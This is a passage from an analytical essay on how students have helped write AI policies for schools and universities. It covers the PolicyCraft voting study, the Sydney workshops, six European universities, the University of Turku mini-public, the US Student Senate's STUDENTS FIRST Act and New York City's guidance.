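Here p is the share of votes in favour and q is the share against. An even split scores 1 and a unanimous vote scores 0. One PolicyCraft rule, which let students use AI to understand course material, passed by 18 votes to 1, with an entropy of about 0.30. Another, which required students to submit their chat logs, lost by 13 votes to 4, with an entropy of about 0.79. A rule that everyone rejects would also score 0, so low entropy indicates agreement, not necessarily approval.

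The groups with PolicyCraft agreed more, by a statistically significant margin. They also found it easier to understand why people disagreed, by about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. Of their edits and new rules, 32% responded to a specific case that someone else had shared, compared with 19% in the other groups. Built-in AI assistants could suggest cases and wording, but the 32 students who had them used them only 26 times in total, so the assistants probably don't explain much of the difference.

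In the second class, however, the two halves passed almost the same number of rules, seven and eight. PolicyCraft did better there mainly because students using it proposed fewer rules that failed. The statistical test also treats the 80 rules as independent evidence, although they came from only four groups. One persuasive student could have influenced many of the rules in a group of 12.

There is less evidence that the rules were better. Students from outside the two classes rated the rules without knowing which version had produced them, and the ratings did not differ significantly between versions. Some found the PolicyCraft rules clearer about particular uses of AI, while others found them too long to keep track of. The instructor of the first class thought PolicyCraft's set was much better. The instructor of the second couldn't decide, because one set was concise and general and the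 other was more nuanced but repetitive.

PolicyCraft seems to help students find rules they can agree on, which matters for legitimacy even if outsiders would be just as happy with different ones. The instructors had the final say. They merged and edited the best-supported rules, asked the students for comments, and applied the result for the rest of the semester.

Students may also learn from writing the rules. At Georgetown University in Washington, students and faculty in two sections of a required first-year writing course drafted an AI policy together. Debelius, Chehak and colleagues (2025) report in *Designing an AI policy* that the students' reflections suggested real engagement with questions about AI and with some central ideas of writing studies. Because the course was required, the exercise reached beyond the volunteers who usually join such projects. However, reflections written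 for a course are a poor test of the policy's quality.

### Do students write lenient rules for themselves?

Lecturers might reasonably fear that students will allow whatever saves them work, because surveys tend to find students more lenient than faculty about AI, as *Participatory, not Punitive* acknowledges. The best response is to look at the rules students wrote. In the PolicyCraft study, the instructors deliberately chose three starting rules that ranged from a total ban to free use. The half of the first class that used the full software changed all three.

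| Topic | Instructors' starting rule | Rule the students passed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading responses | No AI at all | No AI summaries or answers, but AI may correct grammar, translate, or explain a text the student has already read |
| Coding | Free use, with attribution | No large blocks of unchecked code or step-by-step plans from AI, and attribution |
| Project ideas | AI may help, but ideas must ultimately come from students | AI may supply ideas if students improve or research them |

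The students relaxed the first and third rules and tightened the second. They also passed a "three-strike system" that would halve the assignment mark for a first offence, and they barred instructors from using AI for most grading and feedback. The other class was less consistent. For reading responses, the half without case tools limited AI mainly to polishing a student's own writing. The half with PolicyCraft passed no general rule on reading responses, only a ban on submitting directly translated text as one's own.

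The Boston University students wrote even stricter rules. Their *Policy on the Use of AI Text Generation* (2023) required students to attach their entire exchange with a chatbot and explain why they had used it. Under the policy, the professor was to run AI detectors, start from a lower grade for students who declared AI use, and give as little as zero for merely reproducing a chatbot's output.

Strict rules can still be bad, as the Boston policy shows. It gives a student who admits to using AI a lower starting grade, while one who says nothing loses marks only if someone notices. This creates the incentive to hide AI use that the UMBC students described two years later. The policy also relied on detectors before there was much evidence of how often they wrongly flag honest students' work.

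The objection is strongest for rules that require students to prove how they used AI. The UMBC group wanted to abolish chat logs, and neither half of the first PolicyCraft class passed a rule requiring them. These students accepted limits on their AI use but resisted the requirement that would have made those limits easiest to enforce. Self-interest may explain this, though logs can also expose honest students to penalties they consider unfair. The UMBC workshops did not cover punishments, so a lecturer who adopted the ten recommendations would have to decide what happens to a student who exceeds the 50% limit.

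The UMBC participant who had left up to 90% of some assignments to ChatGPT closely fits the lecturers' fear. This student argued that percentages were irrelevant and that nobody should have to cite AI, but the group still recommended a limit on AI use and a form of citation. A student who wants loose rules has to persuade classmates, some of whom do their own work and don't want to compete with a chatbot.

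At Stanford, more than 1,200 first-year students drafted short policy memos on AI for a course on citizenship and voted on them across more than 70 class sections. The winning memo, described in Stanford's *You can’t outsource critical thinking* (2026), asked for graded oral checks and supervised problem-solving, with other written assignments counting for less so that the checks would not add to students' workload. The proposal is demanding, but it is weaker evidence than the course rules. The prize was a meeting with the provost, and students knew from the start that the memo would not become university policy, so it was easier for them to vote for oral exams they would never have to take.

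None of these studies measured whether students followed the rules they had written. The PolicyCraft classes would have been a good place to check, since students there spent the rest of the semester under rules they had helped write.

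## Policy workshops in Australian schools and six European universities

Unlike the rules for Kotturi's course, rules for a whole university or school system need the agreement of administrators and officials, who may never read a student booklet. Organisers in Australia and Europe tried having students meet these decision-makers in person. In New South Wales, researchers tested two kinds of workshop on AI in schools. At six European universities, students led discussions with faculty and staff to draft proposals for AI policies.

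### Two workshops in Sydney

*Governing AI in education* (Gulson, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the Australian workshops, held at the University of Sydney on 19 March and 21 October 2024. Kalervo Gulson, a professor of education policy at the university, led the project with a grant from the Australian Public Policy Institute, a joint venture between government and a group of universities. His team also analysed 499 AI policy documents from around the world and found that only 36 dealt directly with AI in education.

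One workshop was a hybrid forum, in which people with different kinds of expertise examine a technology together. Its task was to design an audit of school software:

1. The organisers introduced ideas of equity in educational technology and explained how a hybrid forum works.
2. Participants looked at several products, named the groups that each would affect, and identified ways it could treat them unfairly.
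3. The organisers presented existing international frameworks for auditing AI.
4. Groups used a template to draft their own audits for schools.

The forum's participants included teachers, principals, academics, education department staff and technology companies. Gulson and colleagues do not list students among them. Participants were concerned about students' consent to the use of their data, vendors' business models, poor infrastructure in some schools and the risk that unfair records would shape students' futures. The published summary doesn't link any of these reasonable concerns to a particular product, which makes it hard for a school to act on them.

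Students did take part in the other workshop, the AI Fairness Game. It was a "serious game", meaning one with a purpose beyond entertainment:

1. Players form teams that mix students, educators, researchers and policymakers. Each team runs a fictional school based on a real demographic profile.
2. Each player takes a role, such as principal, teacher or student.
3. The team receives a scenario about a real use of AI, such as facial recognition or software that tracks pupils' engagement, and discusses whom it could harm.
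4. The team chooses from a menu of policies, such as banning the software, training teachers or consulting students and parents. Every policy has a cost, and some schools have more money than others.
5. The team proposes changes to government or vendor policy for problems that one school can't solve.
6. Players discuss what they learned, both in and out of their roles.

The budgets show players that participation costs money. In an invented example, consulting families costs 3 points and offering an alternative without AI costs 4. A school with 8 points can consult families about the tracking software and still offer an alternative to pupils who refuse it, while a school with 4 points can do only one. The teams in Sydney weighed the consent and transparency they could gain by involving people against the cost of coordinating them.

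Role play can make it easier to disagree, since a student playing a principal can attack a policy without criticising the official beside her. But it can replace experience with guesswork. One participant said that a real student's answer was "obviously the most credible" and that the others "can only ever really guess". That is a good reason to invite students rather than have officials play them. Gulson and colleagues recognise this tension and recommend that players sometimes speak as themselves.

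The game was meant to help people understand existing policy options, not to produce new ones, so the students had no decision to influence. Gulson and colleagues write that students' contributions "reshaped adult assumptions", but they don't give an example. They report that most participants found the discussions inclusive, without saying how many people attended either workshop or how many were students. The organisations they thank include a teachers' union, a principals' council and the software company Moodle, but none that represents students.

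### Recommendations to government

The researchers, not the students, wrote the final recommendations, drawing on the workshops and earlier research. They recommend that schools and regions hold regular roundtables and audits with students, families, teachers and technologists. The results would go into a dashboard of risks and opportunities, giving the state early warning of problems that might not show up in its own data.

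Gulson and colleagues also propose a permanent advisory council on AI in education, with members from government, schools, parents' associations, technology companies and the student body. A senior education official would lead it jointly with an independent academic or a civil society leader. The council would advise on policy and purchasing and might publish an annual report. It could not make decisions, so Arnstein would probably class it as placation. One of the models they cite, an advisory group in Washington State, had one high-school student alongside several kinds of educators and academics. Another, the Australian government's AI Expert Group, consisted of 12 experts. Students could easily be outvoted on a council built on either model.

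The procurement recommendations would give students a better chance of influence, because a school system has more power over a vendor before signing a contract. Underrepresented groups would help set the criteria for a fair product. Panels of educators and students from diverse backgrounds could then test and score products, and contracts could require data on how each product affects different groups. Gulson and colleagues do not say whether a low score from students would stop the department from buying a product.

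Gulson and colleagues say it is critical to include Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander students, people with disability, and people living outside cities. They cite a 2023 survey of a rural community in New South Wales in which 76% of respondents relied on mobile phones for both calls and internet access, compared with 10.5% of Australians nationally. AI tools that need a fast connection and consultations held over video would both serve students in such communities badly. But the researchers do not say whether anyone from these groups attended the workshops, where a team could play the part of a poor rural school without including anyone who had been to one.

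There is no sign yet that a government has taken up the recommendations. The Australian Public Policy Institute's *Shaping the future of AI in schools* presents them as opportunities for federal and state governments but does not mention any government's response. It also points to the National AI Plan, which calls for more community engagement, but that plan came out in December 2025, two months before the recommendations.

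Schools were adopting AI during the 16 months between the second workshop and the publication of the recommendations. The state's education department had already developed its own chatbot, EduChat. The University of Sydney's *Democratising AI in schools* (2025) describes a related project, also led by Gulson, on how staff use EduChat. Schools in that project can join workshops to develop guidance on AI. Gulson describes the aim as policy done with schools, not to them. He presents the workshops as a chance for educators to contribute, but does not mention pupils.

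### Student facilitators at six universities

The American University in Bulgaria (AUBG) first responded to generative AI by banning it. In *Who Should Decide the Future of AI?*, the project's coordinator, Vlada Kolesnikova, told Gem that students and faculty had lost a lot of trust in each other. Faculty struggled to enforce the ban, and students felt they had to use AI anyway because employers expected it and classmates might gain an advantage. Gem works for People Powered, which promotes participatory democracy and funded the project, so the universities' own accounts are a useful check on this one.

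Kolesnikova's centre at AUBG received $15,000 for the project, called AI Aware Universities, and later won a further $100,000 to extend it, according to AUBG. The project's other five members were Central European University, Bard College Berlin, the Bratislava International School of Liberal Arts (BISLA), and two universities in Lithuania, European Humanities University and LCC International University. Representatives of all six planned the project at a workshop in July 2024, AUBG (2024) reports.

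European Humanities University's *AI Aware Universities project* gives the clearest description of how participants were chosen. Students from any discipline could volunteer, whatever they knew about AI. The university planned to choose among available volunteers by lottery, but might give some preference to balance the group. It also held a lottery for staff and sought faculty members from every department. It recruited student leads separately, trained them to run discussions and manage conflict, and paid them a stipend for about six months. The other participants received a gift.

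A lottery among volunteers prevents organisers from picking favourites, but it can easily miss a small group. If 40 students volunteer, two of them disabled, and the university draws ten names, there is a 56% chance that neither disabled student gets a place. The option to balance the group could prevent this, but the call for participants mentions "various backgrounds" without naming disability, income or first language, and the university has not published a breakdown of who took part.

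The universities used different formats. BISLA's *Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a plan for students, staff and faculty to learn about AI through workshops, short courses and visits from December to March, then draw up guidelines together. Bard College Berlin (2025) planned three events: lectures by a former student and a professor, a session where students described how they used AI, and a discussion to draft a new policy for the student handbook.

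Across the six universities, 38 trained students led the discussions. Professors still tended to speak more often, and students hesitated to join in, so the organisers gave everyone two cards. Each person turned one over when they spoke, and after using both they had to wait before speaking again. In a group of five professors and five students, this would give each side up to ten turns, but it would not limit the length of a turn or make students more willing to contradict a professor. Some of the student facilitators were nervous about interrupting professors, though Kolesnikova said that they all "found their way" in the end.

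Kolesnikova had expected many disagreements over the final recommendations, but students and faculty broadly agreed, as did the different universities. According to Gem, students supported limits on AI as much as their teachers did, and everyone agreed that the university community should continue to develop its own AI policies. Kolesnikova found it rewarding to see "so many hands up" at the end. But a show of hands is an unreliable measure of students' views when their professors are watching. The students who tested PolicyCraft voted anonymously, so their agreement is more convincing.

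Gem gives no total number of participants. The 2024 planning workshop worked on a framework for monitoring and evaluation, but Gem reports no results from it. This is a pity because European Humanities University listed building trust among students, faculty and staff as the project's first objective. A short anonymous survey before and after the discussions could have shown whether trust grew. Whoolery and Lucas (2025), who worked at AUBG and Central European University, gave a talk on the project's successes and setbacks. In their abstract, they mention power dynamics and conflicting interests, but say that discussions at both universities led to agreements that supported responsible AI use.

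### From proposal to policy

The recommendations from AUBG would bind faculty as well as students. Trinka's *American University in Bulgaria AI Policy*, a page in a collection of university policies run by a software company, quotes these among others:

- Faculty must state for each assignment whether students may use AI, and how much.
- Students may use AI to brainstorm, find words, expand their notes and write practice questions, but not to write papers or complete coding or mathematics assignments.
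- Students must disclose the extent and nature of any AI help when they submit their work.
- Faculty must disclose AI use in teaching materials, feedback or grading if students would reasonably expect the work to be entirely their own.
- Faculty may not use AI to grade work without human review.
- Nobody may penalise a student solely because of an AI detector's result, and a discussion must come before any grade penalty.

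The rule on faculty disclosure would probably have covered the lecture notes that Ella Stapleton complained about at Northeastern. The permission to use AI like a thesaurus is helpful at a university in Bulgaria that teaches in English. The recommendations also include more handwritten work in class to make AI harder to use. That fits Gem's account of students who accepted limits, but a joint document can't show whether the students wanted this or gave way to their professors.

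Gem writes that administrators, after reviewing the recommendations, "expressed a readiness to implement them in full". But in February 2026, about ten months after the project was due to end, Trinka quoted AUBG's website as saying that the recommendations "are not part of official AUBG policy". The two statements may both be accurate, because administrators can be ready to adopt a rule without having adopted it. AUBG had not promised to adopt anything when it announced the grant, saying that participants would draft a proposal for the leadership to consider. Bard College Berlin likewise left the review of its proposed policy to the faculty. BISLA said that it was already using the same method to develop other policies, but did not name them.

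Readers can easily mistake the recommendations for rules. *Navigating Ambiguity*, by Rogobete, Csuros and Chitez, cites them as evidence that AUBG requires both students and faculty to disclose AI use. This is nearly true for students, because the university's academic catalogue already treats unacknowledged AI use as plagiarism, but the requirement for faculty seems to exist only in the recommendations. The same seems true of the provision that students cannot be penalised on an AI detector's result alone, so a student who relied on it might not learn until her hearing that it was only a proposal.

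### 470 students in Finland

The University of Turku tried a larger process without faculty participants. Kulha, Leino and colleagues organised the Student Compass in spring 2026, while the university was updating its AI guidelines, and describe it in *Artificial Intelligence in University Studies* (2026). It was a deliberative mini-public, in which randomly chosen people learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations.

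The researchers invited every degree student and offered €80 for taking part. In total, 470 students joined 86 small groups, which received information about AI and talked online for about two hours. A trained facilitator supervised each discussion, and each group wrote three recommendations. A language model helped the groups develop these recommendations, because the researchers were also studying the effect of AI on deliberation. They plan to publish those results later, so it is not yet clear how much the model influenced what students proposed.

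The selection was less random than the method's name implies. The researchers invited 591 of the 680 volunteers. They invited all 444 Finnish speakers who signed up by the first deadline, because they expected some to drop out. Only 36 of the 65 speakers of other languages (55%) who met the same deadline got a place, because there were only six English-language groups. The researchers balanced the selection by faculty, and later advertised to faculties with few volunteers. But speakers of other languages may have more at stake in rules on translation tools, and a few more English-language groups would have let them all in.

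The students produced 258 recommendations, which the researchers condensed into six messages. Most were uncontroversial, such as clearer guidelines, training and openness about AI use, but some of the details would require more of the university. The summary recommends that students be free not to use generative AI unless it is central to a course or degree, that staff thoroughly document their use of AI detectors, and that students have the right to know the grounds for any suspicion of misconduct.

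Vice rector Tapio Salakoski received the recommendations in May 2026 and said they were "very much in line with what we have already been doing", according to the University of Turku's *Clear guidelines and training on the use of AI*. If so, the students may have had little effect on the university's policy, though a member of its AI working group learned from them that students knew too little about the AI tools the university already offered, and said it should tell them more.

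Most respondents to the exit survey expected their discussions to influence the university's AI policies. Whether their trust is warranted will depend on the updated guidelines, especially how they treat proposals the university was not already following. Under the mini-public method, the institution is supposed to say what it will do about the recommendations and explain any rejections.

### Mixed groups and student-led groups

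The term "student-led" can obscure who takes part and who decides. At the six European universities, students chaired the meetings, but faculty also took part and university leaders kept the power to decide. At Turku, only students deliberated, but researchers designed the process and supplied the facilitators.

Students in mixed groups probably admit less about their own AI use. After the student session at Bard College Berlin, the project's coordinator there, Jeffrey Champlin, said it was interesting to hear that the college's students "aren't using AI to replace learning". At UMBC, where the professor did not attend, one participant admitted that ChatGPT had done most of an assignment. The two groups of students may have differed, but a student in Berlin who had done the same would have had little reason to tell the college while it was rewriting its rules.

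Faculty can still learn a lot in a mixed group. Gem reports that professors who came in worried about misuse heard students explain how they used AI and why they felt pressure to do so. But students find it easier to tell a professor that everyone feels this pressure than to say what they did in that professor's course. Rule-makers need to know both, because if they hear only about the general pressure, they will underestimate how often students break their policy.

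In return, a mixed group should give students more influence. Students can answer a professor's objection before it defeats their proposal, and professors who helped write a rule have a reason to defend it when their colleagues vote. The students at Boston University had such an ally in their professor. But the mixed groups in this section have led to little policy change. Policymakers played the AI Fairness Game, and no government has announced a change as a result. Faculty at AUBG helped write recommendations that were still not policy in February 2026. The students at Turku met without faculty, yet their proposals went straight to a vice rector whose university was already revising its guidelines. These few cases suggest that a pending decision, and someone responsible for it who has agreed to listen, may matter more than having officials in the group.

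An institution could also use both kinds of group in turn. Students would first meet alone and produce an anonymous account of how they use AI and what they want. They would then negotiate with the rule-makers, who would have to reply to each proposal in writing. The main drawback is the time this takes. The European organisers struggled to keep students involved for several months alongside classes and exams, and a second round of meetings would be hardest for students who also have jobs.

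## A national student assembly in the United States: the STUDENTS FIRST Act

In July 2026, 98 high-school students met in Boston and wrote a model AI policy for every public school in the United States. States and districts make the rules for these schools, and no national body was preparing to adopt a model policy. The students had no pending decision to influence, unlike those at Turku, whose university was already revising its guidelines when they made their proposals.

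Their assembly, the Student Senate, was part of America's Youth AI Festival, which ran from 17 to 19 July. Its hosts were AASA, the national association of superintendents, who run school districts; Day of AI, a non-profit that gives schools free AI lessons and teacher training; MIT RAISE, the university programme that Day of AI grew out of; and the Edward M. Kennedy Institute, which has a full-size replica of the US Senate chamber. The students passed their bill, the STUDENTS FIRST Act, by 82 votes to 16, according to NPR's *Adults have struggled to set rules for AI in school*, but MIT RAISE gives the result as 84 to 14. Nobody seems to have explained the difference.

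### From proposals to a vote

The students started work before they travelled. They researched the subject and sent in draft proposals, according to AASA's *Student Leaders Help Launch National Conversation on AI in Education* (2026). Staff at the Kennedy Institute combined these into a single draft, Langreo reports. The rest took a weekend:

1. Students split into four subcommittees, which dealt with the rules for students, parents, teachers and administrators.
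2. Each subcommittee debated its part of the draft and proposed amendments.
3. The full assembly voted on the amendments, which needed a majority to enter the bill.
4. On Sunday, after a last round of amendments, the organisers let the students fix some of the bill's contradictions.
5. More than 50 students gave one-minute speeches, and the assembly voted on the whole bill.

The late repair to the bill changed at least one vote. Ethan Liu of West Virginia had prepared a speech against the bill because some amendments restricted students' access to AI while others seemed to give teachers wide discretion over it. He instead supported the bill, telling the chamber it was now "in much better shape". Jadelynn Petitjean of Alabama still opposed it as an "unstable foundation". Sarah Zahka of Florida, whose speech appears in AASA's *The Students First Act* (2026), urged her colleagues to approve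 the bill but conceded that it had inconsistencies.

The 82 votes therefore show that most delegates thought the bill was a good start, but not which of its 49 provisions they liked. Each amendment had won a majority, but delegates may never have voted separately on the parts of the staff's draft that nobody amended. PolicyCraft, by contrast, had students vote on each rule individually.

### Writing and graded work

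In 2025, the organisers planned for the students to pass a "Student AI Bill of Rights", according to Day of AI and MIT RAISE (2025). The final text, *The STUDENTS FIRST Act* (Student Senate, 2026), has 15 provisions on students, nine of which impose restrictions or duties. Students may never use AI for "the act of writing" or to complete artistic assignments. After eighth grade, they may use it for editing, brainstorming and studying. They need a teacher's permission to use it on an assignment and must cite how they used it, or the school will treat it as plagiarism.

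Many delegates feared that their classmates were letting AI think for them. Campbell McHenry of Mississippi told NPR that, without rules, students would use AI "as a brain" and not as a tool. Lucia Herrera of Missouri complained that an early draft let students use AI before they knew how to use it. Her subcommittee responded by requiring AI lessons on topics such as bias, privacy and misinformation as soon as pupils start using devices in class.

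The bill also bans AI on "all graded assessments", with a zero as the default penalty. NPR describes this as a ban on graded tests, but the text seems broader, since it refers elsewhere to "written graded assessments" that teachers must check with a detector. If these include essays, a tenth-grader could not use AI to edit a graded essay. However, another provision lets parents use AI to help with graded work if the teacher has explicitly allowed it, which implies that teachers can make exceptions. The bill also forbids students to put assignments directly into an AI platform. If that covers a student's own essay, she could hardly use AI to edit it.

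A district could solve most of this with definitions. It could ban AI in supervised tests, allow it for editing graded coursework with permission, and let students use it freely for practice.

One penalty needs to be revised as well as defined. If a parent uses AI to help with graded work without the teacher's permission, the student faces suspension or expulsion at the school's discretion. A student who cheats with AI on her own would normally get a zero for a first offence, so she could be punished more severely for something a parent did, possibly without her knowledge.

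### After an accusation

Unlike the policies from Pu's workshop, the STUDENTS FIRST Act gives accused students a right of appeal. It also requires teachers to investigate a detector's result themselves before reporting a student, and guarantees that two school officials will examine the work. Teachers may not rely on AI alone to decide that a student has misbehaved.

But the Act requires teachers to use one standard detector, chosen with their district, for written graded assessments. AASA's *Students from All 50 States Produce National Framework for AI* (2026) describes the Act's appeals and human review but leaves this requirement out. A district with 5,000 pupils who each hand in 20 pieces of graded writing a year would run 100,000 checks. If every pupil did their own work and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of it, a lower rate than some detectors have, teachers would have 1,000 false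 flags to investigate. The requirement also conflicts with the Act's protection for teachers who choose not to use AI tools, because most detectors are AI tools.

The Act sensibly advises students to keep their document histories in case they need to defend themselves, but this puts part of the burden of proof on them, as Australian Catholic University did. A student who drafts on paper, or on a computer she shares with her family, may have little evidence. The school does not have to let her see the detector's report or speak before it decides, and it has no deadline to finish its review.

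The Act lets teachers decide whether to require an oral defence of work they suspect. A student who wrote her own essay can often prove it by talking about the essay, though this is harder for someone who is anxious or still learning English. The oral defence would protect students better if those accused could ask for one themselves.

### Refusing AI, and the parents' veto

High-school students may refuse to use AI tools in class without giving a reason, and the teacher must then give them an alternative assignment. Younger pupils don't have this right, so they depend on their parents.

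An early draft gave parents a full veto over their children's access to AI. Many delegates objected that students needed to learn to use AI. Tatiyana Reaves of North Carolina argued that parents with complete control would hold students back, because many adults "don't even know what AI is themselves". Isabella Stringer of New Hampshire objected more broadly to the section on parents, saying, "We cannot legislate parenthood."

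The final text drops the explicit veto but keeps something close to it. Parents should sign off on the coming year's AI use, and schools must set up opt-out procedures. The Act does not specify what happens if a parent refuses to sign or how to settle disagreements within a family. If a 16-year-old wants to use her school's AI tutor and her mother opts her out, the mother can cite the opt-out provision, while the daughter can cite the provision that promises every student access to at least one school-approved AI tool.

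### Confiding in a chatbot

Delegates also argued about what a school's chatbot should do when a student asks it for emotional support. Several worried about students who tell a chatbot about their sexuality or a mental health crisis and expect the conversation to stay private. Dylan Dornack of Iowa replied that if a student is in crisis or thinking of suicide, the software must alert a person, "whether or not that student is fearful that they might get outed".

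According to NPR, the students agreed that the chatbot should alert school officials. The Act, however, only requires the chatbot to detect requests for emotional support or "life advice", refuse them and take action, which "may include" alerting officials. A school could therefore comply without setting up alerts, even for the suicidal students Dornack wanted to protect.

The rule is also much broader than his argument. Suppose a boy asks the school's chatbot how to tell his parents that he is gay. The chatbot has to refuse, and the school may set it up to report him, which the students at iSAT's 2021 workshop would probably have called snitching. Under the Act, the officials who could receive the report include secretaries and school resource officers, who are usually police officers stationed in schools. The Act does not prohibit them from telling his parents.

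A narrower rule could have met both concerns. Schools could require an alert to a trained counsellor when a student's life seems to be in danger, forbid reports about other personal matters, and tell students beforehand how the system works. The software would still misjudge some messages. But under the Act's rule, a student who knows the school's chatbot may report him can use another one at home, which may not alert anyone.

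### Poor schools, disabled students and second-language learners

The requirement for AI lessons led to a debate about money. Om Lala of California pointed out that teachers already lacked resources, and Tristan Tjetjep of Tennessee asked how "underprivileged schools" would pay. The students added a request for "proportional" federal funding for the states, with a minimum for each.

The Act does not define "proportional". If it means in proportion to enrolment, a poor district might get no more per pupil than a rich one. Suppose two districts of 10,000 pupils each receive $500,000. One already has trained teachers and enough laptops, so it can spend the money on better software, while the other needs all of it to catch up. A formula that gave more for each pupil from a low-income family would have addressed Tjetjep's point better. Marissa Donjuan, a delegate from Colorado, told Langreo that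 the students had not really considered where the money would come from.

For disabled students, the Act recommends that schools allow AI-based support in individualised education programmes and 504 plans "when appropriate". It also forbids teachers to enter sensitive, identifiable information about students into AI tools when writing these plans. But the bans on AI in writing and in graded assessments include no exception for disabled students. A student with dyslexia whose plan allows an AI writing aid would have to ask which rule takes precedence. Federal disability law would probably protect her, but a model policy should make this clear to teachers. The Act also requires lockdown browsers for graded online assessments. These stop students from opening other programs, which can include software that some disabled students need.

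The Act does not mention students who are learning English. It has no rule on translation tools and no safeguard in case the compulsory detector makes more mistakes with their writing. Schools may not use AI to profile students by ethnicity, religion, appearance, beliefs or values, but the list omits disability, first language, income and sexuality.

The promise of an approved AI tool for everyone is probably the most useful provision for students from low-income families, who may not be able to pay for a subscription. Several delegates called for more equal access at the opening press event. Whether a school can afford a good tool depends on the same unspecified funding.

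### Who had a seat

States had two seats each, as in the real Senate. California's public schools have about 5.8 million pupils and Wyoming's about 90,000:

| | Pupils | Seats | Pupils per seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 5,800,000 | 2 | 2,900,000 |
| Wyoming | 90,000 | 2 | 45,000 |

A pupil in Wyoming therefore had about 64 times as much representation as one in California. The organisers named 100 delegates, but only 98 took part, so two states must have had just one delegate each.

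However, most pupils in either state had no chance of a seat. AASA's governing board picked one district from each state, and that district's superintendent chose both students, according to AASA (2026). California's district was ABC Unified, which selected its delegates from ten video applications. It has 17,000 pupils, about one in 340 of the state's total.

The way school leaders chose students probably affected the bill more than the unequal weights did. None of the disputes NPR describes set large states against small ones, but superintendents have reasons to send students who will represent the district well. Donjuan, for instance, was already the student representative on her school board. A student who had been suspended over a false accusation might have pushed harder for a hearing before any punishment, but would have been an unlikely choice.

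Sarah Yezzi, the Kennedy Institute's chief education officer, called the delegates "a very diverse group". The organisers published the delegates' names but do not appear to have published figures on their race, family income, first language or disabilities, so outsiders cannot check her description. The organisers covered travel, lodging and meals, which removed an important obstacle for poorer students, though students with weekend jobs would still have lost wages.

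### The organisers' promises and interests

In June, AASA (2026) promised that the students' work would have "real-world impact". The organisers made firmer commitments to send the Act to AASA's more than 10,000 members and present it through webinars, public discussions and school visits. EdSurge's *On AI Policy, Students Have Plenty to Say* adds that students would get chances to keep refining their recommendations. None of the announcements commits a district to adopting the Act or to explaining a decision not to adopt it.

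This was a missed opportunity, because school leaders from across the country attended the same festival. While the students debated the bill, the superintendents went to their own workshops on AI. The organisers could have asked each superintendent to take the Act to their school board and send the two delegates a written reply.

The organisers also had a stake in the result. Day of AI supplies lessons and teacher training, and the Act would require schools to provide both. Its web page for the bill, *Student Senate STUDENT FIRST Act* (2026), has a banner inviting visitors to register for its training. The training is free, but a non-profit still benefits when more schools use its materials. The festival was the planned finale of a campaign to spread Day of AI's curriculum, and its sponsors included the software company MathWorks and the e-commerce technology company Rokt.

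Day of AI's director, Jeffrey Riley, said at the opening press event that AI "could start the next revolution in education" if schools used it thoughtfully. AASA had already described the task as writing a policy for the responsible and productive use of AI, so it would have been awkward to propose that schools not use AI at all.

There is no evidence that the organisers pushed for particular provisions, and Riley had said that they wanted to avoid being prescriptive. The students had good reasons of their own to ask for AI lessons. They also banned AI from a lot of schoolwork and gave high-school students the right to refuse it, which a company selling AI to schools would have been unlikely to suggest. The organisers more likely influenced the result through choices they made beforehand, such as who could attend and what the students would be asked to write.

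### What has happened since

No district is known to have adopted the Act as its policy, but Brandon Boswell, a science teacher in Weston, Florida, told Langreo that it led him to add oral examinations to his own AI policy. His students now know that he may question them about their work if a detector flags it. Gyimah Whitaker, who heads the City Schools of Decatur in Georgia, said the Act would help her district write its first AI policy. She liked its emphasis on training teachers but was not convinced they needed a state course every two years. Donjuan planned to present the Act to her school board.

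Boswell and Whitaker had both attended the festival's events for educators, so their interest is weak evidence of how the thousands of school leaders who only received the text will respond. But Decatur is a promising test because it has to write a policy.

National Campaign for Justice asks people to write to their representatives in support of a federal law that draws on the Act's sections on teachers and administrators. Its appeal, *Tell Congress to Follow Students' Lead on AI Rules for Schools*, does not ask Congress to adopt the restrictions on students.

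North Dakota planned a similar exercise closer to a real legislature. According to the North Dakota Department of Public Instruction (2026), high-school students from across the state were to hold a two-day legislative simulation on educational technology and AI in the state's House chamber in November, to give lawmakers students' views before the 2027 session. Lawmakers did not have to follow those views, but they did have the power to pass a law.

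### Student councils inside schools

In *Enhancing student agency through school AI councils*, Rebecca Winthrop (2026) of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, calls for a more permanent arrangement in which schools set up student councils on AI. She argues that these councils can help address key concerns about AI in schools and give students a meaningful part in decisions.

A standing council has advantages over a weekend assembly. If a school plans to buy an AI detector, its council could ask in October how often the detector wrongly flags second-language students, and question the vendor's answer before the school signs the contract. In June, it could ask how many students the school had accused and how many it had cleared. The Boston delegates went home before any school could respond to their bill. Council members would also know their own school, whereas the delegates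 had to write one set of rules for both rural Wyoming and Los Angeles.

A school council has less reach than the assembly because one school's students can't do much to change a national vendor's product or a state law. They may also hesitate to criticise a head teacher who writes their references. A council can also be as unrepresentative as the assembly if the head picks its members. In a school of 1,000 where 300 pupils come from low-income families, a council of ten could reserve three seats for them, fill those seats by lottery and meet during the school day.

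The STUDENTS FIRST Act includes a weaker version of Winthrop's idea. It requires administrators to consult students, staff and families before drafting AI rules, and to set up a committee to monitor AI use and collect feedback, but it doesn't give students a seat on that committee. The delegates may have assumed students would be members, or, like the art students in Greater Boston, they may not have thought of students as people who make school rules. A district that adopts the Act could correct this by making the committee a student council or by giving students a fixed share of its votes. The council could start by voting on each of the Act's provisions and asking the district for a reply.

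## New York City's school AI policy, 2023 to 2026

The students in Boston wrote rules that no school system had to adopt. In New York City, parents led a campaign that appealed directly to the people who run the largest school system in the United States. The city issued loose guidance on AI and, within six months, followed it with a one-year ban for younger pupils. Students joined the campaign, but the new rules do little about some of their complaints.

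### From a ban to a traffic light

In January 2023, the city's education department blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks, citing "negative impacts on student learning". Four months later, Schools Chancellor David Banks reversed the ban, writing that "knee-jerk fear and risk overlooked the potential of generative AI". Both quotations appear in a history of the policy by BetaNYC, a civic technology group whose director served on the transition team of the current mayor, Zohran Mamdani. The history mentions no consultation with parents or students before either decision.

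The city had no general rules for AI in schools until 24 March 2026, when it published preliminary guidance. Chalkbeat, an education news site, reports that the city education department's AI Task Force wrote the guidance with advice from an outside AI Advisory Council. The council's members included people from Google, OpenAI and other companies that hoped to sell to the city's schools. In its announcement, New York City Public Schools (2026) said scholars, educators and school leaders also sat on the council, but did not mention students or parents.

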